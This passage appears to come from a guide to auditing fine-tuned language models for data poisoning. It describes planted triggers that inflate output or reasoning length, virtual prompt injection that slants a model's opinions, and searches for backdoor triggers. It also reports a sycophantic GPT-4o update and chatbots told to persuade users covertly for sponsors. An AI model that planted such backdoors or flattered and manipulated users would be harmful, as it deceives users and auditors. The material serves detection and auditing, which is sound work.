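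Fine-tuning can increase factual errors even when every example is true. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this with questions that a model had to answer from memory, varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model hadn't learned in pre-training. The model learned these examples more slowly than those consistent with its pre-training. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

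*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later work. A fine-tuned model may respond to an unfamiliar question by imitating the answers it saw for unfamiliar training examples. Training may also make the names in the new answers more probable everywhere, even where they don't belong.

Suppose the museum fine-tunes its assistant on an accurate catalogue of objects that no other source describes. The assistant may then start to attribute other museums' paintings to artists in the catalogue. The error count would rise, correctly showing that the assistant had become less reliable, but the cause would be the new facts, not an attack. A clean model trained on the same catalogue should show a similar rise.

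Without such a model, an auditor can read the errors and check whether one false claim recurs. Repetition is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove poisoning. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on neutral text often gave the same wrong figure, 133, even though they hadn't been trained on the posts.

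## Experiments that measure output length

An auditor can count the tokens in an answer without a reference text or a judge, and without knowing whether the answer is true. An attack meant to run up the user's bill may change only the length of the answers. But harmless fine-tuning also changes length, often more than an attack does on ordinary prompts.

### What to record

A single average for the whole model hides most of the information in the token counts. Auditors learn more if they record the count for every answer, group the counts by kind of request and report their spread. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) gives the mean, median, standard deviation, quartiles, minimum and maximum for each dataset. On trivia questions, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of a small Llama model lowered the median only from 5 tokens to 4, but the answers became much more uniform in length, with the standard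 deviation falling from 4.3 to 1.6.

The longest answers matter most for detecting attacks that prolong the output. Suppose the museum sends the same 1,000 questions to a clean model and a suspect one, and caps every answer at 4,096 tokens. The suspect model answers 985 questions normally and reaches the limit on the other 15.

| Tokens per answer | Clean model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 180 | 181 |
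| Mean | 200 | 258 |
| 95th percentile | 390 | 405 |
| 99th percentile | 480 | 4,096 |
| Answers that hit the limit | 0% | 1.5% |

The median barely changes. The mean rises by 29 percent, but it would also do so if every answer had grown by that much. The problem shows up in the 99th percentile and in the share of answers at the limit. The 15 answers at the limit account for almost a quarter of all the tokens.

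The true length of an answer that hits the token limit is unknown. With a limit of 256 tokens, a 300-token answer and an endless one both count as 256. Empty and nearly empty answers also need a separate count, because some attacks suppress the output. Wan and colleagues, for example, observed two-character answers.

Evaluators also have to judge length against the request. A 150-token summary is reasonable if the user asked for a paragraph, but about five times too long if they asked for a sentence.

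### A trigger that overrides a request for brevity

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* measures this with an inflation rate:

$$\text{inflation rate} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{mean length with the tested instruction}}{\text{mean length with the instruction to be terse}}$$

Both lengths come from the same model, so a model that is wordy in general doesn't score higher for that reason alone.

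The experimenters used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters to summarize documents. Each document came with a short and a long reference summary, and the instruction asked for either a terse or a verbose one. In 2 percent of the terse examples, they put "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" before the instruction and supplied the long summary. They trained clean models on the same data without this change.

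The Multi-LexSum dataset covers civil-rights lawsuits, and its short and long references average 30 and 157 tokens. The CNN/DailyMail dataset contains news articles, with short and long references of 65 and 200 tokens. Multi-LexSum has only 1,129 usable training cases, so poisoning 2 percent of them affects about 23 examples.

This table shows how many times longer the summaries became when the prompt contained the trigger. Each figure is an average over 200 documents and ten training seeds.

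| Dataset and trigger | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits, "seriously" | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Lawsuits, "Tell me seriously" | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| News, "seriously" | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| News, "Tell me seriously" | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

In the clean models, the same words changed the length by less than 7 percent.

The effect on news was smaller partly because the long reference summaries were only about three times the length of the short ones. The experimenters also stopped news summaries at 256 tokens, which may have cut some short. An average of 2 could mean that every summary doubled in length, or that about half tripled while the rest stayed short. An auditor would need the distribution of lengths to tell which happened.

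The quality scores showed little sign of a problem. When Qwen3-0.6B summarized the lawsuits, summaries triggered by "seriously" scored 0.465 on ROUGE-L and 0.356 on BERTScore, compared with 0.447 and 0.335 for long summaries that the user had requested. An LLM judge rated the triggered summaries 3.88 out of 5 for relevance and 4.36 for consistency with the source, almost the same as the requested ones. On news, the triggered summaries' overlap scores fell between those of the short and long summaries.

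However, the experimenters scored the triggered summaries against the long references. An auditor who didn't know about the attack would use the short reference, because the prompt asked for brevity. A 200-token summary could score at most about 0.26 on ROUGE-L, even if it contained the whole 30-token reference. The model's proper short summaries also scored only about 0.25, so a token count would be a much clearer warning than ROUGE-L.

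Without the trigger, the poisoned models' terse summaries were 95 to 112 percent as long as the clean models'. They were longer in 17 of the 20 comparisons, so the poison may have had a slight general effect. But on the lawsuits, even the largest increase, 9 percent, was only about three tokens. An auditor could not rely on a difference that small without several matched clean models for comparison.

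Another version of the attack used a request for brevity as the trigger, pairing "Briefly summarize the above text" with long summaries. In Qwen3-0.6B, the instruction then produced summaries 6.8 times as long as "Tersely" did, and in Qwen3-8B, 7.1 times as long. The effect spread to words such as "succinctly" and "compactly", so an honest user could easily set it off.

The clean models also wrote noticeably longer summaries for some of these synonyms, although the increase was smaller. They had learned to link short summaries specifically with "Tersely". An auditor who tried "briefly" on a suspect model and saw longer summaries would therefore need to try the same word on a clean model.

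### Searching for the phrase that lengthens answers

The same experimenters built a detector that searches for the trigger. It needs the model's weights and 150 clean examples each of terse and verbose summaries, but not the training data. It works as follows:

1. Try every English token in the model's vocabulary as a trigger, and measure how many tokens it adds to the summaries.
2. Subtract a penalty if the token changes the model's internal state in the same direction as a request for a verbose summary.
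3. Keep the ten best candidates and try adding another token to each.
4. Stop when a longer phrase improves the score by less than 10 percent.
5. Flag the model if the best phrase lengthens the summaries by more than a set threshold.

The penalty is needed because words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" lengthen the output of any working model. In one poisoned model, "Expanded" added 240.2 tokens and "seriously" added 221.2, and a search on length alone ranked "Expanded" first and "seriously" 150th. The detector then subtracted 500 times each word's similarity to a verbose request, which was 0.124 for "Expanded" and 0.073 for "seriously". This reduced their scores to 178.2 and 184.7, moving "Expanded" down to 100th place and "seriously" up to seventh.

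To choose the penalty weight and the threshold, the experimenters fine-tuned ten copies of the suspect model, planting a nonsense trigger in five of them.

The detector flagged at least eight of the ten poisoned models in every setting, but also 13 of the 80 clean models. The search on length alone flagged slightly more of the poisoned models, but also 66 of the 80 clean ones.

Recovering a three-token trigger would take roughly 6 to 17 hours on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, depending on the model. Including the ten copies, the whole procedure would take about 30 to 87 hours. The auditor must also suspect this kind of damage in advance, because the search looks only for phrases that turn a short summary into a long one.

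### Endless output and needless reasoning

Other attacks increase a model's computation by making it write until it reaches the output limit or reason far longer than a problem requires. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys these attacks, including some that alter a model's weights directly.

In an early experiment, described in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained an extremely long, repetitive answer, and compared it with a version fine-tuned on ten clean examples. On 100 requests to repeat a word or phrase, the clean version's output averaged 489 tokens and the poisoned version's averaged 16,384. Since 16,384 was the limit, every answer from the poisoned version must have reached it.

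On ordinary prompts, the poisoned model's answers were slightly shorter than the clean model's (316 tokens versus 321 on one test set, 205 versus 214 on another), and the quality scores were identical. Requests for other kinds of long output, such as articles and source code, didn't set off the behavior either. If one test prompt in 1,000 had asked for repetition, the mean length would have risen by about 16 tokens and the median wouldn't have changed, but the answer to that prompt would have stood out because it reached the output limit.

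Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an attack can lengthen those steps while leaving the answer short. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10 to 40 percent of the fine-tuning data for such models. A trigger then made the reasoning 7 to 64 times as long on two sets of mathematics problems. An auditor who counted only the tokens in the final answer would have missed the increase.

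Liu and colleagues counted the attack as successful when the reasoning was more than twice the clean median length, and it succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of runs. An auditor using this rule should first count how often a clean model's answers exceed that threshold, because ordinary lengths are skewed and some clean answers also exceed it.

The attack preserved correct answers in only some of the models, although the paper describes it as preserving them. The two largest models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, lost little or no accuracy. Two smaller models lost more than 80 percent on simple arithmetic problems in the stronger version of the attack, so an accuracy test with the trigger would have exposed them too.

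In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) made the amount of extra reasoning depend on how often the trigger appeared. They fine-tuned five models on 300 examples, 200 of them poisoned, and trained clean versions on the original 300. Across three datasets, the trigger made the output 2.2 to 5.8 times as long as the clean model's. Accuracy usually rose, which they attribute to the extra checking steps, so the poisoned models would have looked better on a benchmark.

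They report that length was basically unchanged without the trigger. On the two mathematics datasets, it changed by −10 to +27 percent. On CoT-Flan, a mixed set of reasoning problems, length increased more, as these average token counts show.

| Model | Clean model | Poisoned, no trigger | Trigger once | Trigger twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 51 | 62 | 217 | 276 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 50 | 75 | 200 | 272 |
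| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 50 | 66 | 199 | 281 |
| Marco-o1 | 49 | 68 | 195 | 273 |
| QwQ-32B | 50 | 87 | 200 | 280 |

All five poisoned models produced outputs 22 to 74 percent longer than their clean versions did on prompts with no trigger. The differences are only 11 to 37 tokens and come from 100 problems per dataset, but they are consistent. An auditor with a matched clean model might therefore have found a reason to investigate by comparing output lengths for each task.

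### Innocent causes

Harmless fine-tuning can change output length far more than this. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three models new facts from biomedical articles or technical documents, using 9,600 question–answer pairs for each subject. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

After this training, the median response shrank from 190 words to 20 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and from 242 to 42 on MATH-500. When asked to write a letter to a friend about voting, in lowercase, one model produced a single eight-word sentence that contained a capital letter.

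Accuracy fell by 45 percentage points on IFEval and 28 on MATH-500, but by only 0.4 on MMLU, where the models only chose among fixed options. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers shrank most tended to lose the most accuracy. Shorter output can therefore be a good sign that a model has become worse, but it is poor evidence of poisoning. Fore and colleagues' training data, which contained false climate claims, also had short answers, and their model's output shrank in much the same way.

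Other training data can also lengthen the output. *$\pi^2$* (2026) found that answers were consistently longer after fine-tuning on reasoning examples with a median length of 1,480 tokens. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that fine-tuned models generally wrote more than their base models.

The length of the training answers doesn't always predict whether fine-tuning will make a model's output longer or shorter. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) fine-tuned a wordy model, Phi-3-mini, on human-written answers. This was expected to make its answers more concise, but they grew by about a quarter relative to the target length. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have disturbed the model's ability to stop. An auditor therefore needs to compare a suspect model's output with that of a clean model trained on similar data, not just with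 the training examples.

Changing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for each conversation, can also alter output length, but doesn't always. When Yi and colleagues told their poisoned models to answer as concisely as possible, output without the trigger stayed nearly the same length, and a single trigger still roughly doubled the length. The auditor should give both models the same system prompt, output limit and sampling settings, and repeat the test with several wordings of each request.

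### How length sways an LLM judge

An LLM judge may score a longer answer higher even when it is no better. An attack that lengthens answers could then raise a model's quality score, while harmless fine-tuning that shortens them could lower it.

AlpacaEval is a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against itself with different prompts. Its win rate was 50 percent with the standard prompt, 22.9 percent when they asked for concise answers and 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

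They corrected for length by fitting a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, and tanh limits the influence of very large differences in length.

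Setting the middle term, which accounts for length, to zero and averaging the result over all the instructions gives an estimate of the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose two models are equally good, so that $\theta$ and the last term are zero, but one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. If $\phi$ is 0.6, the longer answers win 61 percent of the time. Without the length term, the win rate returns to 50 percent.

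In the experiment with different prompts, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. It also raised the rank correlation across models with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Some of the remaining gap may be real, since a very short answer can leave out useful information. But the correction is also imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23 to 29 percent as the length instructions changed. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposes comparing each answer with a reference of similar length instead, but this assumes the references are equally good at every length.

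A length correction can also hide the damage from poisoning. If a poisoned model returns almost nothing when the trigger is present, the regression could attribute its lost comparisons to short answers and remove those losses from the score. Dubois and colleagues constrain the length coefficient slightly to prevent developers from raising their scores in a similar way by cutting off bad answers. If a model pads its answers, the correction removes the advantage that padding gives it with the judge but doesn't penalize the extra tokens. Auditors therefore still need to report token counts beside the corrected score.

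Newer judges vary in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges preferred answers expanded with filler, one preferred the shorter versions and one was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, which was the correct choice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but cautions that results could differ with other tasks and scoring instructions.

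Auditors can test their own judge by padding copies of a clean model's answers without adding information, then asking the judge to compare each copy with the original. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a related way to find padding in a suspect model's answers by compressing each answer and checking whether the shorter version keeps its meaning.

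## What human reviewers notice and miss

Human reviewers can notice problems that no score was designed to measure, such as an odd tone or repeated mentions of the same café. They also miss a great deal in fluent text, and they may look harder for faults in a model they already suspect. How much an auditor can conclude from a review depends on its design.

### Setting up a blind review

Suppose the museum wants to compare its suspect assistant with a matched clean model. A sound review could go as follows:

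1. Send both models the same prompts, with the same system prompt and sampling settings.
2. Remove anything that identifies the model, and show each pair of answers in random order.
3. Give the reviewers written criteria that name particular faults. Is every date right? Does the answer recommend a business? Does it leave out something the visitor needs?
4. Ask specialists, here the curators, to judge any criterion that depends on facts.
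5. Have two reviewers label every answer separately before they discuss any of them.
6. Mix in some answers with deliberate faults, to measure how many the reviewers miss.
7. Reveal which model wrote which answer only when the labels are final.

Blinding can fail if the two models write differently. In the climate experiment, fine-tuning made the answers so much shorter that a reviewer would soon have learned to tell the models apart by length. The auditor can check for this at the end by asking reviewers to guess which answers came from the suspect model and seeing whether they do much better than chance.

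Only pairs in which exactly one answer has a fault help to distinguish the models. Suppose that in 300 pairs, reviewers find a fault only in the suspect's answer nine times and only in the clean model's answer once. If both models were equally prone to faults, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. These 10 pairs therefore give the auditor some evidence of a difference, even though the other 290 don't.

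### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two reviewers often disagree, the criteria may be too vague or the task too hard. But the plain percentage of agreement can be misleading when faults are rare, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged answers at random at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

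Suppose two curators each label 100 answers:

| | Curator B flags | Curator B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Curator A flags | 6 | 4 |
| Curator A passes | 4 | 86 |

The two curators agree on 92 of 100 answers. Each flags 10 percent, so by chance they would both flag 1 percent and both pass 81 percent, which makes the expected agreement, $p_e$, 0.82. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. If half the answers had been faulty, and the curators had both flagged 46 and both passed 46, they would still have agreed on 92, but kappa would have been 0.84 because the expected agreement would have been only about 0.50.

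When faults are very rare, one or two labels can change kappa a great deal, and if both reviewers pass every answer, its formula becomes zero divided by zero. An auditor should therefore report the four counts beside kappa.

Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two people with no medical training might both accept a dose of 50 mg when the correct dose is 5 mg. The deliberate faults in step 6 measure accuracy separately. Reviewers also agree more easily when the question is narrow. In the bushfire experiment, two blinded reviewers had to decide only whether an answer contained one particular claim, and they never disagreed.

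### When reviewers need to know the subject

Reviewers can spot some false answers by their tone. In the climate study, most readers would have noticed the combative answers, but the one about sea levels looked useful and would have misled anyone who didn't know the true figure. The same problem arises in medicine, where the consequences are more serious.

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). NYU Langone, the medical center where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

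The study concerns pre-training data, so its figure of 0.001 percent doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. That share of a 100-billion-token pre-training set is a million tokens, but in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 equally long examples it would be a tenth of one example.

The team's remedy was to check a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software can look up whether a link stated in the output exists in the graph. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a trade-press report, presents the check as a replacement for existing benchmarks and says it could catch about 90% of the harmful content.

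Such benchmarks can also miss poisoning introduced during fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that poisoned medical models scored about as well as clean ones on the standard tests.

Even if a check catches nine-tenths of harmful content, clinicians would still have to look for the remaining tenth and reject any false alarms. The check also depends on what the graph contains. If the graph links a drug to a disease but records no doses, a tenfold overdose would pass. An answer that leaves out a warning could also pass, because every link it asserts may be correct.

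### What ordinary readers notice

Most people who use a fine-tuned model are not specialists, and they usually see one answer at a time. Several experiments have tested whether such readers notice planted opinions or advertising. The experimenters steered the models with hidden instructions or settings instead of poisoned training data. The results therefore show what readers notice in slanted text, but a poisoned model might slant its answers more or less strongly.

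In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias.

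| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The low scores came mainly from people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, but those who did were 80.1 percent accurate on average in naming the books. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6 percent reported bias.

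A panel of readers would catch more biased models than one reader would, but also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of five readers has a 22 percent chance of noticing the bias and a 10 percent chance of complaining about a clean model. If one complaint is enough to flag a model, the panel catches the biased one 71 percent of the time but also flags a clean one 41 percent of the time. Requiring two complaints lowers these rates to about 30 and 8 percent.

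The 10 percent is an assumption, but the experiment suggests it is reasonable. Dividing the detection scores in the first two rows by the accuracy of the participants who reported bias implies that roughly 10 to 12 percent of participants in those rows reported it. This isn't a true false alarm rate, because those systems did favor sponsored books by position.

Fact-checking would have exposed little of the persuasion. Outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The chatbots more often added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two habits were most strongly associated with a sponsored sale. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average, or 29 words longer when the chatbot was hiding its intent. A reviewer's criteria should therefore cover how an answer describes the alternatives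 as well as the product.

Readers may also see planted content without recognizing it as planted. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for writing, planning and other tasks. Some versions of the chatbot worked a product into every answer where one was even remotely relevant. Between 67 and 88 percent of the people who used these versions noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" label said they hadn't noticed it.

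Participants rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than its answers without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. An auditor relying on these users' quality ratings would have preferred the model with the planted content.

One mention of a product is weak evidence of planted content. A visitor who asks the museum's assistant about lunch and hears of one café has no reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who reads 20 answers about lunch side by side can see that 19 of them name the same café, and can check whether the clean model does the same. Reviewers looking for planted content should therefore see answers to similar requests together.

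People noticed political bias more often. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Republicans and Democrats to discuss unfamiliar policies and a city budget with GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Afterwards, 54 percent of the participants who talked to a biased version said it was likely or definitely biased.

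That figure is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Fisher and colleagues were interested only in missed bias, so their analysis of detection didn't separate out users of the neutral model who wrongly thought it was biased. If half of those users had also called their model biased, the 54 percent would mean almost nothing. Participants who recognized the bias were still influenced about as much as the others, although the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

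The biased versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority. They differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasized, with more about security in the conservative version, for example. A reviewer searching for manipulative language could easily have passed all three.

A fixed political questionnaire distinguished the models far more clearly than the participants did. The neutral version took no position on 76 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for the conservative version and 0 percent for the liberal version.

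Warnings don't reliably protect readers either. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favored one side. The attitudes of people who had the assistant moved toward its position, and most were unaware of the bias. PsyPost reports that most of them called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and that warning people before they wrote didn't reduce the shift. Even people who used none of the suggested text shifted, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

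Readers who don't recognize a change can still provide useful evidence of it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were which, and judged the writers to be more opinionated, competent and positive when AI had helped them. The writers objected to many of these distortions when they learned of them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

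An auditor could borrow this design by asking reviewers how favorable each answer is to a product or a party, rather than whether it is biased, and then comparing the two models' average ratings. This could reveal a bias even if no individual reviewer suspects one.

### Testers' doubts and the GPT-4o update

When reviewers feel that something is wrong but the scores are good, an auditor has to decide which to believe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The fault in that update came from OpenAI's own training, not from poisoning.

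The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

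Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

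OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well in such a test. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but the model hadn't been trained on them.

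OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative evidence, even when measures such as A/B tests look good. But one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right. Testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and the account includes no count of those cases.

An auditor can follow up a vague objection with another test. The testers could point to the answers that bothered them and try to describe what those answers had in common. The auditor could then write a criterion, such as "agrees with a user who is plainly wrong", collect new prompts that invite this behavior, and have other reviewers compare the new and old models without knowing which is which. If the difference disappears, the first testers may have been reacting to an unfamiliar style.

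### Cost and coverage

Lay readers are fairly cheap. Salvi and colleagues paid $2 for a session of about 11 minutes, and Fisher and colleagues paid $15 an hour. Specialists cost more, and careful checking takes longer than casual reading. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for claim-by-claim checking.

Suppose two reviewers each read 300 answers from a suspect model and 300 from a clean one, at three minutes per answer. That takes 60 hours in total, which costs $900 at $15 an hour, or $9,000 at an assumed specialist rate of $150 an hour. If the planted behavior appears on only one prompt in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once, and specialist review would cost about $90,000.

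Even then, reviewers have to recognize the behavior. In the earlier harbor-tour example, 300 prompts gave a 43 percent chance that the planted lie would appear at least once. If a reviewer recognizes it only a quarter of the time, the chance of finding it falls to 13 percent. Adding a second, equally observant reviewer who works independently would raise that to about 22 percent.

Hiring more or better reviewers could bring the figure closer to 43 percent but never above it, because the prompts set that limit. If none of the 300 questions mentions the harbor tour, even the curators will see only accurate answers and correctly pass them all.

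## Targeted probing of models with known planted behaviour

Reviewers can judge only the answers that the test prompts produce. An auditor who suspects a particular fault can instead write prompts that should bring it out. Targeted probing means searching for a particular planted behaviour, or for the prompts that trigger it. The less the auditor knows at the start, the more they have to search. The options for the museum's assistant might look like this.

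| The auditor knows | A possible probe |
|---|---|
| The question and the planted answer | Ask repeatedly when the east wing opened, and count how often the answer is 1931 |
| The suspected subject or behavior | Ask many questions about the harbor tour, or try many words that might make the assistant claim the museum is closed |
| A list of possible tasks | Compare the assistant with its base model on rhymes, summaries, directions and so on, then examine the tasks that changed most |
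| Nothing in particular | Let a person or an AI agent talk to the assistant and propose explanations for anything odd |

Researchers can measure how well these probes work by planting the behavior themselves and then checking whether a probe finds it.

### A known question and answer

If a clean model wrongly gives 1931 as the opening year in 1 percent of its answers, the probability that it would do so in at least 5 of 20 answers is about 1 in 730,000. A suspect model that gives 1931 in 5 of 20 answers is therefore very unlikely to be doing so by chance. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted secret prompts and answers during pre-training. Because they knew both, they could test for a match, and the one they found had a probability below $10^{-55}$ of occurring by chance.

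Auditors rarely know this much. A correct reply to the direct question also doesn't show how the model will behave when a decision depends on the fact, as Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game demonstrated.

### Planted opinions about a named subject

In virtual prompt injection, an attacker trains a model to respond as if every request about one subject ended with a hidden instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) had one model answer questions about the subject with the instruction attached, then removed the instruction from the stored examples. The training data therefore contained slanted answers to ordinary questions but no trigger word.

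They fine-tuned Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 52,000 examples, 520 of them poisoned. For comparison, they trained a clean version with ordinary answers to the same kinds of questions. They then asked each model 200 new questions about the subject, had ChatGPT label each answer's attitude, and had GPT-4 grade its quality from 1 to 10. They also graded answers to 218 general requests. Each cell gives the clean model's result followed by the poisoned model's.

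| Subject | Negative answers | Quality on the subject | Quality on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.5% → 44.5% | 7.1 → 5.3 | 5.2 → 5.0 |
| OpenAI | 4.0% → 72.0% | 6.8 → 4.4 | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| Abortion | 8.5% → 32.0% | 7.0 → 6.4 | 5.3 → 5.2 |

The original Alpaca, without the extra questions, gave negative answers 0, 6 and 10 percent of the time on the three subjects.

General quality fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise, but the same kind of grade fell by 2.4 points on questions about OpenAI. An ordinary quality score can therefore reveal this attack if the test questions cover the affected subject. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that models with planted biases largely kept their general abilities.

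Yan and colleagues read the slanted answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources. Counting attitudes across many answers avoids some of this difficulty, because the auditor only needs to find a difference in how often two models express a given attitude.

That count has to be compared with a clean model's, since clean models also criticize some subjects. Suppose a clean model answers questions about abortion negatively 10 percent of the time and a poisoned one does so 32 percent of the time. An auditor who asks 20 questions and flags any model with at least five negative answers will catch the poisoned model about 82 percent of the time and wrongly flag the clean one about 4 percent of the time. Checking 1,000 subjects this way would take 20,000 questions and produce about 43 false alarms for a clean model, so it helps to have a reason to suspect a few specific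 subjects.

Yan and colleagues also wrote questions of the same kinds about related subjects, to check whether the attack affected those subjects too. An auditor can use the same design to distinguish a model that disparages one company from one that has become negative about every company.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted negative opinions about Elon Musk in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the strongest version for each model, 55 to 100 percent of answers that discussed him were negative, compared with 0 to 3 percent of answers to prompts that didn't concern him. This comparison is weaker than the one with a clean Alpaca because it doesn't show how an unpoisoned model would describe Musk.

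### A known behavior and an unknown trigger

The Musk models belong to a collection of about 800 poisoned models that Hughes and colleagues built to test ways of finding triggers. When the trigger appears, other models in the collection comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests "safe" or give gloomy responses. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a style of slang. Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

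Their most successful search was also the simplest:

1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger to the list.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position where the trigger appeared in training.
3. Count how often the suspected behavior follows.
4. Rank the candidates by that rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and among the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97 percent of the time, more often than any other candidate did.

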